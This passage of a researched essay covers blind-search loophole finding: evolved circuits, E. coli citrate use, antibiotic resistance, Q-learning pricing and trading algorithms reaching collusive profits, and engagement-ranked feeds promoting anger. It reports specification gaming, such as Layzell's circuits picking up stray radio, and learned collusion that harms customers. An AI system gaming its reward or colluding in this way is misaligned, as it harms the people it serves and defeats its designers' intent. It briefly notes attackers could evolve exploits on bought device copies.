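Thompson then tried to find which cells the final circuit needed. He fixed the output of as many cells as he could without spoiling the circuit's behaviour, which left 32. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output, including one especially important cell whose own output led nowhere. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

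A human engineer would not have found this design. Thompson points out that predicting such a circuit on paper would require equations for the electrical behaviour of every piece of metal and silicon in it. Engineers avoid this by dividing a system into parts and restricting how the parts may affect each other. One such restriction is digital logic, which treats every signal as a 0 or a 1. Nothing in the genetic algorithm encoded such restrictions, and it used whatever the transistors happened to do.

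This suggests that a world model can sometimes hinder a search. A model saves trials by ruling out candidates, but loopholes are often among the candidates that people wrongly rule out. An engineer's usual model of the chip implies that an unconnected cell does nothing, so a searcher who screened candidates with it would have thrown out designs like the one that won.

Still, the circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the temperature range of about 10°C to which the chip had been exposed during the experiment. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones.

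Thompson also expected trouble on other chips, since no two are exactly alike. The paper reports no test on a second chip, but he did move the circuits to another corner of the same one. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, while another circuit in the population scored within 0.1% of perfect. After another 100 generations, which took about seven hours by the same arithmetic as before, the search had a perfect circuit again.

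The circuit transferred rather badly, but the search recovered quickly. An attacker who practises on their own copy of a device can easily run seven more hours of trials in their laboratory, but may be unable to do so on the target if it belongs to a bank.

### The accidental radio

Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, later evolved oscillators, circuits that produce a steady wave. He used ten transistors on a board of programmable switches and aimed for a frequency of 25 kHz. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) that ten of the 20 runs came within 1% of that frequency.

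Layzell's first experiments rewarded only oscillation, and they failed because transistors almost never start to oscillate by chance. He therefore added a reward for any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. Some circuits then scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and those signals stayed steady for the roughly two milliseconds that the measurement lasted.

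A radio needs an aerial, and since none had been provided, the circuits used the board's copper tracks as one. The tracks were connected to a switch that was open and therefore supposed to be out of use.

Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator is a clear case of specification gaming outside a simulator. He rewarded circuits for producing a strong signal at the right frequency, and the easiest way to do that was to pick up a signal from a nearby computer.

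Other circuits relied on their surroundings in different ways. Some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not, in practice, have produced the radio. Whoever writes a simulator has to specify how each outside influence affects the circuit, and has to leave out whatever seems irrelevant to keep the computation manageable. A person simulating an oscillator has no reason to include the radio emissions of the office computers, so a search inside that simulator couldn't find a circuit that uses them.

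This is more a limit on knowing in advance what to simulate than on simulation itself. The circuit that needed an oscilloscope attached also worked in a simulation that represented the oscilloscope as a simple resistance, but by then the researchers knew to include it. The simulated oscillators failed to run even with all the stray capacitance expected in the real circuit. Swapping the real circuits' transistors for nominally identical ones shifted their frequency by up to 30%, so the circuits depended on differences too small to appear on a parts list.

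A search run in a simulator to find loopholes in a physical system will find some false ones, like the simulator fault that the sliding robot in the first section exploited. It will also miss some real ones, like the features Layzell's circuits exploited, which existed only in the laboratory.

### Twelve populations and one discovery

The trials in these experiments ran one after another on a single piece of hardware, whereas in bacterial evolution many trials happen in parallel. Each cell is a trial, the variation comes from random copying errors in its DNA, and the feedback is whether it leaves more descendants than its neighbours.

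In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestral strain to see whether evolution would repeat itself. The experiment, known as the LTEE, is still running. *Return of the coli* (2025), on its website, records samples from generation 82,500.

The bacteria live on glucose, but their flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. According to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), there is much more citrate than glucose, so a cell that could eat it would have a huge advantage. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that no population managed this for over 30,000 generations, although each had undergone billions of mutations.

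In 2003, one of the twelve *E. coli* populations evolved the ability to use citrate. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, dates the first weak citrate users to just before generation 31,500. Stronger ones took over shortly after generation 33,000, and the population grew several-fold. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues note in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* that the other eleven populations had still not evolved this ability after 70,000 generations.

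*E. coli* already has a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. A chance duplication of a stretch of DNA put a copy of the gene under the control of a switch that is on in the presence of oxygen. The search therefore did not have to produce a new transporter, because it could turn on one that had already evolved.

Citrate use may have taken so long to evolve because the mutation is extremely rare, or because earlier mutations had to come first. To test these explanations, Blount replayed evolution from ancestors frozen at different points. He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, and none among nine trillion descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations produced citrate users significantly more often.

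By the formula for repeated trials, if one in 2.8 trillion original cells could use citrate, the chance of finding none among 8.4 trillion would be only 5%, so the true rate is very probably lower. Blount concludes that earlier mutations had raised the odds to a level that was still very low but high enough for citrate use to evolve.

*Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, a later paper on the same experiment, gives a fuller account. Some of the bacteria had adapted to feeding on acetate, a waste product, which changed their metabolism so that access to citrate, previously harmful, became slightly useful. Rival mutations with large benefits had also become rarer, so a weak citrate user was no longer quickly outcompeted.

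Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, reject this explanation. They and their colleagues obtained bacteria that could use citrate within 12 to 100 generations when citrate was the only food. They attribute the long delay in Lenski's flasks to weak, intermittent selection and a defective gene in the strain he happened to choose. But they used a different strain in their own experiments, which weakens the comparison, and Lenski and others consider the results irrelevant to his flasks. Blount's replays are also some evidence against Minnich and Hovde's account, because conditions were the same for early and late bacteria and only the late ones produced the trait with any frequency.

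Both sides, however, attribute the delay to a lack of reward for partial progress. In Lenski's flasks, a first step towards using citrate brought no advantage, or one too small and too brief to matter. Minnich and Hovde's bacteria had nothing else to eat, so the first step helped them a great deal, and they achieved more in a few dozen generations than Lenski's did in trillions of trials.

### Antibiotics

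Antibiotics are a human defence against bacteria, and resistance to them is a real exploit. Bacteria evolve it without understanding what the drug is or how it works. Resistance is by far the largest case of blind search defeating a defence, and resistant infections kill large numbers of people every year.

Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, made the process visible by letting *E. coli* spread across a 120 by 60 centimetre plate on which the antibiotic concentration rose in steps towards the middle. At each step the bacteria stopped until a mutant appeared that could grow in the next zone. Its descendants then spread to the next boundary. With one drug, the bacteria took ten days to reach and cover the strongest zone, and those sampled there were 10,000 times as resistant as the original strain. With a second drug, they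 took twelve days and were 100,000 times as resistant.

When the plate went straight from no drug to the highest concentration, the bacteria never got across. A moderate middle zone let them through, but one that was too strong held them up. Adapting to a zone is like getting one byte of the lock right. Bacteria that do so gain empty territory, where they multiply into a population large enough for the next rare mutation to appear.

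More mutations did not help much. Several lineages lost part of the machinery that corrects copying errors and then accumulated at least five times as many mutations as the others, but they reached the highest concentration at about the same time. Most of the extra mutations seem to have neither helped nor hurt.

The best solution also did not always win. Some mutants behind the advancing front were more resistant than the bacteria leading it, but they could not get past because their neighbours had used up the food around them. When Baym and colleagues moved a few of these mutants ahead of the front, the mutants grew where the leading bacteria could not.

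Laboratory plates leave out gene transfer between bacteria, one of the worst features of resistance in hospitals. Bacteria can pass genes even to other species, so a solution found once may spread to populations that never searched for it. *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli* (2025), which used a smaller version of the plate, notes that its design did not capture this transfer, which plays a major role in clinics. Fuzzers that share their saved inputs have a similar advantage over fuzzers that work alone.

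Doctors can use evolution's need for small steps against bacteria. If resistance to each of two drugs requires its own mutation, and each mutation occurs in one cell in a billion, then only one cell in 10^18 will have both by chance. When a patient takes both drugs together, having only one of the mutations doesn't help a cell survive, because the other drug still kills it. This is a large part of why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. The protection weakens when one of the drugs fails to reach part of the body, since bacteria there can evolve resistance to one drug at a time.

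### What other searchers lack

Minnich and Hovde cite an estimate of about 10^14 cells in Lenski's experiment by the time citrate use was established. Most were exact copies of their parents, so there were far fewer distinct variants than cells. Still, the number of cells is roughly 400 million times the number of trials in Thompson's experiment. His chip, running one five-second trial at a time, would have needed about 16 million years to complete 10^14 trials.

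A generation in Lenski's flasks takes around four hours, nearly 3,000 times as long as one of Thompson's trials. The bacteria made up for their slowness with enormous numbers of simultaneous trials, each of which required almost no resources.

An organisation can't easily reproduce this, because it has to build and pay for each trial, while a bacterium builds the next one out of its food. When a variant does well, its share of the population grows, so more of the later trials automatically build on it. A company has to recognise that it has found a partial solution and then decide to spend more money on it.

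Bacteria also do not need the search to succeed. Lenski's twelve populations lived on glucose for 15 years without using citrate, and eleven still do. A criminal group or a laboratory would have run out of money or patience long before completing 30,000 rounds of experiments without a result.

The biggest difference is in d, the chance that a failed trial ends the search. A single cell that meets an antibiotic without the right mutation usually stops growing or dies, so d is close to one for that cell, but it is close to zero for the population because the other cells carry on and the drug does not change in response. (Doctors and drug makers do respond, with different prescriptions and new drugs, but over years.) Someone who tampers with a power station has one body and one identity, and the operators will react to the first failure.

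Most such attempts would fail simply because they would take too long. Thompson's 250,000 trials are few by the standards of fuzzing or biology, but they would take 684 years on industrial equipment that allowed one trial a day.

Blind search remains practical only on physical targets that resemble Thompson's chip. The chip could be reconfigured almost instantly, the search could not break it, and a machine measured the results. The processors in the previous section meet much the same conditions, and they belonged to the people who searched them for undocumented instructions and faults. Thompson planned to evolve circuits on about ten chips at once, held at different temperatures, so that the results would work on any chip of that type. He expected no loss of speed because the chips would run in parallel. The same method would help anyone who can buy several copies of a device and wants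 an exploit that works on every copy, including those other people own.

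## Pricing and trading algorithms that learn to keep profits high

A shop's price meets most of the conditions that made Thompson's chip suitable for blind search. Software can change it in a second, a bad price loses a little profit but breaks nothing, and the sales records show how well each price did. By 2015, more than a third of the vendors of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing, according to a study cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020).

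Sellers earn more, and customers pay more, when no seller undercuts the others. Competition law therefore forbids sellers to agree on prices. It is much more lenient when sellers reach high prices without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion, partly because people are thought to find this extremely difficult. If simple algorithms can do it by trial and error, they defeat the purpose of the law without breaking it, even if nobody intended them to.

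### A table of estimated profits

Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning algorithms compete in a simulated market to see whether this would happen. They used the simplest version of Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a table. Each row is a state, here the two prices that the seller and its rival charged in the previous period, and each column is a price the seller could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the present and future profit from charging that price in that state.

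In every period, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It finds the row for the last pair of prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row. Sometimes it picks a price at random instead, to find out what happens.
3. It records its profit π and the rival's new price, which together with its own price gives the next row.
4. It replaces the estimate Q in the cell it has just used by

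(1 − α)Q + α(π + γ · max Q′).

The second bracket is the target from the first section, where profit is the reward and max Q′ is the highest estimate in the next row. The learning rate α sets how far a single result moves the estimate towards that target. The other 3,374 cells don't change.

The table doesn't describe demand or the rival's costs, aims or methods. The algorithm treats the rival's last price as just another observed fact about its environment.

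### What the algorithms learned

In the simulated market, two sellers each offer one product that costs 1 to make. A seller's share of the potential customers is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1),

so it falls as the seller's own price p₁ rises and grows as the rival's price p₂ rises. Solving this for the competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its price alone, gives about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92.

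Each seller earns about 0.34 per period at the monopoly price, compared with 0.22 at the competitive price. But if one seller undercuts the other by lowering its price to 1.66, it earns 0.41 in that period and the other earns 0.20. Two sellers who care only about the current period will therefore end up back at the competitive price of 1.47.

Calvano and colleagues measured success by the profit gain,

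Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is now a seller's average profit once learning has finished, π_N is the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. They tried 10,000 combinations of settings for learning and experimentation, with 1,000 simulated markets for each. The average profit gain was always between 70% and 90%. A gain of 85% means that each seller earns about 44% more than under competition.

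High prices alone do not prove collusion, since a badly trained algorithm might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one of a pair of trained algorithms to cut its price for a single period. In markets where both sellers had settled on a price of 1.78, the other seller responded by cutting its price to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the first cut. Both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The first cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and on average it reduced the total discounted profit of the seller that made it by 3 to 4%.

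The algorithms learned to punish price cuts without a programmer writing a rule for it. In the rows for situations where the rival had just cut its price, a low price had the highest estimate after training. Undercutting had a low estimate because low prices had followed it during training. Each table therefore contained a good deal of information about how the rival would react, although neither algorithm had started with any.

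Two further tests support this reading. Algorithms with no memory of past prices can't respond to a price cut, and they priced almost competitively. Algorithms that gave little weight to future profits did too. When that weight, γ, was 0.35, the profit gain was only 16%, and the coarse grid of prices could account for most of that. The effect was weaker but still present with more sellers, with an average gain of 64% for three and 56% for four.

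The setup contained some knowledge of the market. The 15 permitted prices ran from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and the researchers calculated both from the demand equation, which a real seller does not have. When the researchers extended the range down to just below cost, the profit gain fell but stayed above 60%, so the choice of prices explains only part of the gain.

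### "Artificial stupidity"

To punish a rival's price cut, an algorithm must remember earlier moves, give some weight to future profits and observe clearly what the rival did. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that Q-learning algorithms in a simulated financial market can keep their profits high without such punishment.

In each period of the simulation, several speculators know the true value v of an asset. They place orders alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets the price, raising it when the total is high. Another group of investors buys when the price is below the asset's usual value and sells when it is above. The more of an undervalued asset the speculators buy, the closer they push its price to v, and the less each earns per unit.

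A simplified version with two speculators shows why they would all like to trade less. Let m be the asset's average value, k the effect of each unit ordered on the price, and u the noise traders' order. If the speculators order x₁ and x₂, the first one's profit is

(v − m − k(x₁ + x₂ + u)) · x₁.

On average, u is zero. If each speculator chooses the best order given the other's, both order (v − m)/3k. If both ordered a quarter less, (v − m)/4k, each would earn 12.5% more. But each could then earn even more by secretly increasing its order, just as a seller can by undercutting.

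In quiet markets, the algorithms learned to trade cautiously while the price stayed near its expected level, and aggressively after it had strayed far from that level. The threat of aggressive trading made cheating unprofitable. Such a threat works only if traders can tell from the price when somebody has cheated, and if the speculators' own orders don't move the price too much. Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders cannot sustain such threats if the market is too noisy or its prices too efficient.

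In those markets the algorithms did not learn to make threats, but they still earned more than competitive profits, because all of them made the same mistake. It works like this:

1. In the formula above, the noise traders' order changes the profit by k · u · x₁. Luck therefore matters more for a large order, which brings both bigger wins and bigger losses.
2. The learning rate α does not shrink, so recent results weigh heavily. A few unlucky trades can push the estimate for a large order below the estimate for a small one, even if the large order is better on average.
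3. The algorithm then stops placing large orders. Their cell in the table receives no new results, so the error stays there.
4. Good luck has no such lasting effect. An algorithm that overestimates a large order keeps placing it, and further results bring the estimate back down. Later on, a run of bad luck may still eliminate it.

Suppose a small order always earns 8, while a large one earns 30 or −10 with equal probability, which is 10 on average. Assume the algorithm's estimates are correct at the start, and ignore future profits. If α is 0.2, a single loss lowers the estimate for the large order to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. That is below 8, so the algorithm switches to the small order, even though the large one is better on average. If α is 0.01, the switch takes eleven losses in a row. Random experiments could lead the algorithm back to the large order, but it runs fewer of them as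 training goes on.

If only one speculator had this bias, it would simply lose profit. When all of them have it, they all trade cautiously, the price stays further from v, and each earns more than under competition. Most of the extra profit comes from noise traders. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", to distinguish it from collusion through threats, which they attribute to artificial intelligence.

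The evidence that these are two different mechanisms is fairly good. In quiet markets, profits rose when the researchers reduced the noise further or made the algorithms more patient. In noisy markets, reducing the noise lowered profits, and patience hardly mattered. Profits there depended mainly on α, and algorithms that forgot faster earned more, as expected from the explanation.

So a lack of understanding can make the harm possible. With an accurate model of the market, each speculator would have placed larger orders, and competition would have returned. This also makes the arrangement fragile, since a single speculator with a better algorithm could exploit the rest. Dou and colleagues reply that the others would then upgrade too, leaving everyone with lower profits. When they let the algorithms choose their own learning rates, the algorithms sometimes settled on crude ones together.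 This is weaker evidence about real trading firms, where people choose the software and want to beat their competitors. All the speculators in the main simulations also used the same algorithm with the same settings, which helps both kinds of collusion. Dou and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept.

In 2026 slides for the European Central Bank, Goldstein described newer work by the same team on trading agents that plan ahead instead of only reacting to the last price. These agents learn to buy aggressively together, which pushes the price up into a bubble, and then to sell out together, which ends in something like a crash. Q-learners that trade too little make markets less liquid and prices less informative. Agents that plan ahead also make prices more volatile, so they can hurt people who never traded with them. Goldstein adds that early theoretical work suggests people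 may still have an advantage over AI traders in many cases.

### The dispute over speed

Learning took far longer in the first experiments than a shopkeeper would accept. At a mid-range setting, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed 850,000 periods on average, and with more experimentation they needed several million. In the version examined most closely, each algorithm chose about 250,000 prices at random while learning.

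Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested whether a more modern algorithm would learn faster. He used the same simulated market but replaced the table with two neural networks. One estimates the value of any price in any situation, so a single result also changes the estimates for similar prices. The other chooses the prices, and it can experiment more in situations where the best price is still unclear. The method is still model-free and has no information about demand or the rival's reasoning. Some pairs of these algorithms learned to collude within 50,000 periods.

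| Periods needed | One price a day | One an hour | One a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850,000 (Calvano and colleagues) | 2,300 years | 97 years | 1.6 years |
| 50,000 (Frick) | 137 years | 5.7 years | 35 days |

The last column applies to few shops. Frick points out that a period has to be long enough for customers to respond to the new price and for the profit to show. If a petrol station changed its price every minute, its profit in each minute would depend mostly on which cars happened to pass. Trials are much faster in financial markets and on websites that learn from every click.

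Frick's results are also weaker than the headline figure suggests. In 36% of his tests, the rival's response made a one-period price cut unprofitable. But the share was 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, so passing this test is not enough to show collusion. The average profit gain was about 30%, less than the 40% that two sellers would have gained by picking prices at random from the same range. However, where undercutting was profitable, it typically gained only hundredths of a percent, so sellers had little reason to do it.

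Training in a simulator could in principle solve the speed problem, because one of Calvano and colleagues' sessions takes a few seconds of computer time. But a seller's environment includes its rival. When the researchers paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, because each original pair had settled on its own prices and responses. It then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Thompson's circuits behaved much the same way when he moved them to another corner of the chip.

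### Artefacts, and the word "collusion"

Some economists think such results reveal more about the algorithms' design than about markets. Frick describes experiments by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which the algorithm used economic theory after each period to work out what the other prices would have earned, then updated its estimates for every price. It learned much faster, and prices typically ended up at the competitive level.

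*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how the design can matter so much. The algorithms it studies have no memory of the rival's prices, so they cannot learn to punish price cuts. Suppose both are charging the high price. Now and then one tries the low price, finds it profitable and switches to it. The other soon follows, and the low price becomes much less profitable for both. Each algorithm lowers its estimate of the profit from the low price. But it now rarely tries the high price, so its estimate for the high price stays about where it was when both charged it. Before long the high price looks better again, and both return to it. The cycle disappears if the algorithms update all their estimates at the same speed.

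*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) goes further by studying algorithms that aren't even given the information that a rival exists. Two such algorithms repeatedly choose between a high and a low price, and each receives data only on its own profits. In the long run, they never collude if both keep experimenting at random forever, sometimes collude if their experiments die out over time, and always collude if both use the same kind of deterministic algorithm. The simplest case is two exact copies that start out alike. They always choose the same price, so each gets data showing that the high price earns more than the low one, but no data on what happens when only one of them cuts its price.

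In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues reply to Asker and his co-authors that algorithms which update one estimate at a time and experiment at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. The forced price cuts in the original Calvano study are good evidence for that, but they are not evidence about the cases without punishment, which do depend on details of the software.

The cause of high prices makes little difference to customers, who pay them even if they result from a design fault in a shop's pricing software. Frick mentions another modern algorithm that reached profit gains above 80% in around 5,000 periods by always charging high prices, without punishing rivals for undercutting it. The lack of punishment matters a great deal for how long the harm lasts, because any rival who notices such an algorithm can undercut it freely.

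In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion", counting 322 variants of it in their paper. He argues that to collude is to have a secret agreement, yet they deny any "agreement, communication, or intent" in their abstract. His objection is reasonable for artificial stupidity, in which no algorithm responds to what another one does, but weaker for the algorithms that punish price cuts. Economists commonly define collusion by the system of rewards and punishments that keeps prices up, and those algorithms use such a system.

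### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) reviewed the early literature and concluded that simulated markets were too simple to show much about real ones, where learning algorithms face many more problems. The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between price and cost.

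The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden, lasting changes in the price patterns that such software tends to produce. Most of the changes they found dated from around the time the software became widely available. Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, and a station whose margins were about to rise anyway might have been more likely to buy it. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, assuming that headquarters do not base the decision on conditions at one station.

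Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Assad and colleagues reported in a 2020 draft that, in markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. Frick puts the increase in that case at almost a third. Weaker competition explains this pattern well, but better demand prediction or labour savings alone can't easily explain it, because they would also benefit a station without competitors. Clark and Ershov, two members of the team, write a little more cautiously in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) that adoption "may have softened competition".

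The study cannot show what kind of algorithm the stations used. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available. The software may have learned by trial and error, or it may equally have followed rules written by people who knew what happens when every station matches its neighbour's price. Several competing stations may also have bought it from the same supplier, whose program would then have set prices for all of them.

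Margins rose gradually over a couple of years, and Frick says prices changed about once an hour. Two years of hourly prices make about 17,500 periods, roughly a third of what his algorithms needed and 2% of what Calvano and colleagues' needed. So the stations' software probably did not learn from scratch as the simulated sellers did. It could have learned from old data or from many stations at once, or it may not have learned at all. Frick also cites a study by Byrne and de Roos of petrol stations where people took about as long to learn to coordinate their prices.

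The German study is therefore good evidence that pricing software can harm customers, and rather poor evidence that understanding-free search was responsible.

### High prices without an agreement

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Dorner explains that courts read this as requiring an agreement, or a "meeting of minds", and usually look for evidence that the firms communicated. He quotes Judge Richard Posner's observation that the law forbids sellers to agree not to compete but does not require them to compete.

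Courts accept this without approving of the resulting prices. In another passage that Dorner quotes, Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, argued that no court could devise a workable remedy, because a judge would have to order a firm to set its prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions, which no sensible firm could do.

Breyer's argument is weaker for software, because programmers can remove an algorithm's access to competitors' prices, as some economists have proposed. But Douglas and colleagues' algorithms had no such access, and many still settled on the high price. Calvano and colleagues suggest instead that authorities could demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of the firm's market, which they cannot do with a sales manager. In *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI*, also from 2020, the same four researchers joined the economist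 Joseph Harrington in calling for a change in the law. Douglas and colleagues, however, cite research suggesting that even an audit of an algorithm and its data may not reveal whether it has learned to charge more than the competitive price.

Legislators have so far focused on software that competitors share. California's Assembly Bill 325, enacted in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026, prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade and coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. It also makes such cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to rule out the possibility that the sellers acted independently. New York passed a law, also in October 2025, against landlords setting rents with software that coordinates prices among several owners. Neither law clearly covers two sellers whose separate algorithms have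 each learned, without any agreement, that undercutting the other is unprofitable.

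## Ranking systems that learn what holds attention

A social media feed gets feedback faster than a pricing algorithm, which has to wait for customers before it learns whether a price was good. The feed shows somebody a post, records within a second or two whether they stop to read it, and then shows them another. People therefore can't rely on slow trials to protect them from whatever a feed might learn to do to them.

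In his Belfer Center essay, Schneier says that recommendation engines have already learned to do harm by pushing people towards extreme content, although nobody programmed them to. They kept trying things and did more of whatever raised engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. In his view, "a pretty basic automated system" was enough to discover that extreme content holds attention.

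### How a feed learns

Platforms earn their money from advertising, so they want users to stay. As *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, a 2025 review, points out, that goal is too general to tell a computer which post to show a particular person next. The computer needs something it can predict and count. A typical system works roughly like this:

1. It removes illegal posts and picks a set of candidates for the user.
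2. A model predicts how likely the user is to react to each candidate in various ways. Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction in April 2023, including reposting, replying and lingering for at least two minutes.
3. The system combines the predictions into a score and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top.
4. It records what the user does.
5. Engineers retrain the model on the new records, and the cycle starts again.

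The score in step 3 is usually some kind of weighted sum,

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

where p₁ is the predicted chance of one reaction, such as a like, and w₁ is the number of points the company assigns to it. Suppose a friendly post has a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while an angry post has chances of 3% and 4%. If a like is worth one point and a reply half a point, the friendly post wins by 0.055 to 0.050. If a reply is worth ten points, the angry post wins by 0.43 to 0.15. The model learns from users that angry posts get replies, but engineers decide how much a reply is worth.

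Companies also compare whole ranking systems in A/B tests, which give a new version to one random group of users and the old version to another. People usually propose the new version, but nobody needs to know why it works. Suppose users average 45 minutes a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they differ) of 60 minutes. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of δ minutes takes about 16 × 60²/δ² people in each group. Detecting a 1% change, or 0.45 minutes, therefore takes about 280,000 people per group, which a large platform can easily supply.

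According to the review, a platform like Twitter has around 42 million daily users, each reading a few hundred posts. Each post shown is a trial, and when one fails, the user just sees a dull post and scrolls on. At 200 posts per user, the platform runs 8.4 billion trials a day, or nearly 100,000 a second. Calvano's simulated sellers needed 850,000 periods to learn to keep prices high, and a feed runs that many trials in about nine seconds.

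### What Twitter's ranking promoted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter from February 2023. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the top ten tweets from the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. Both feeds reflect whom a person follows, so comparing them shows what the ranking adds to that choice.

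The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random political tweet from the ranked feed would be angrier than one from the other feed about 70% of the time. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations.

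Milli and colleagues tested whether the system showed people angry tweets because they liked them, by asking users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they valued the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. At least for politics, then, the system raised engagement by showing people tweets they said they wanted less.

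Ranking by what users say they want also has problems. When the researchers reordered the same tweets this way, hostility fell, but almost entirely because fewer tweets attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

The audit covers one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It is good evidence that the ranking favoured anger and partisanship, which are somewhat milder than the "extreme content" Schneier describes. The best-known version of his claim was that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to political extremists. Later studies that Milli and colleagues cite found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites, so their own choices may explain much of that viewing.

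### Do feeds change their readers?

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran a large experiment with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). They moved a random group of consenting users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, so Meta's ranking had apparently been limiting some bad material.

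The change had no significant effect on affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party) over periods of up to three months. In the Niskanen Center's podcast on the wider project, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, Guess discussed related experiments that reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts. Those experiments didn't change political attitudes either.

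These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few months of ranked posts make people much more hostile, but weaker evidence about what feeds have done over many years. Turning off the ranking for some users does not change what everyone else writes, and people may have learned to write the kind of post that the ranking promotes.

Turning off a ranked feed may also fail to undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among the 3,759 who had already been using the ranked feed, switching to the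 chronological one did not move their views back.

Gauthier and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed afterwards. This makes Meta's null result less reassuring, though the people whose views changed had previously used a feed that was not X's default and may differ from other users. Neither switch affected polarisation. An engagement target could explain why the feed favoured conservative posts, but so could a decision by the platform's owner.

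*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of hostile posts directly, using a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds on X during the 2024 election campaign. A language model picked out posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

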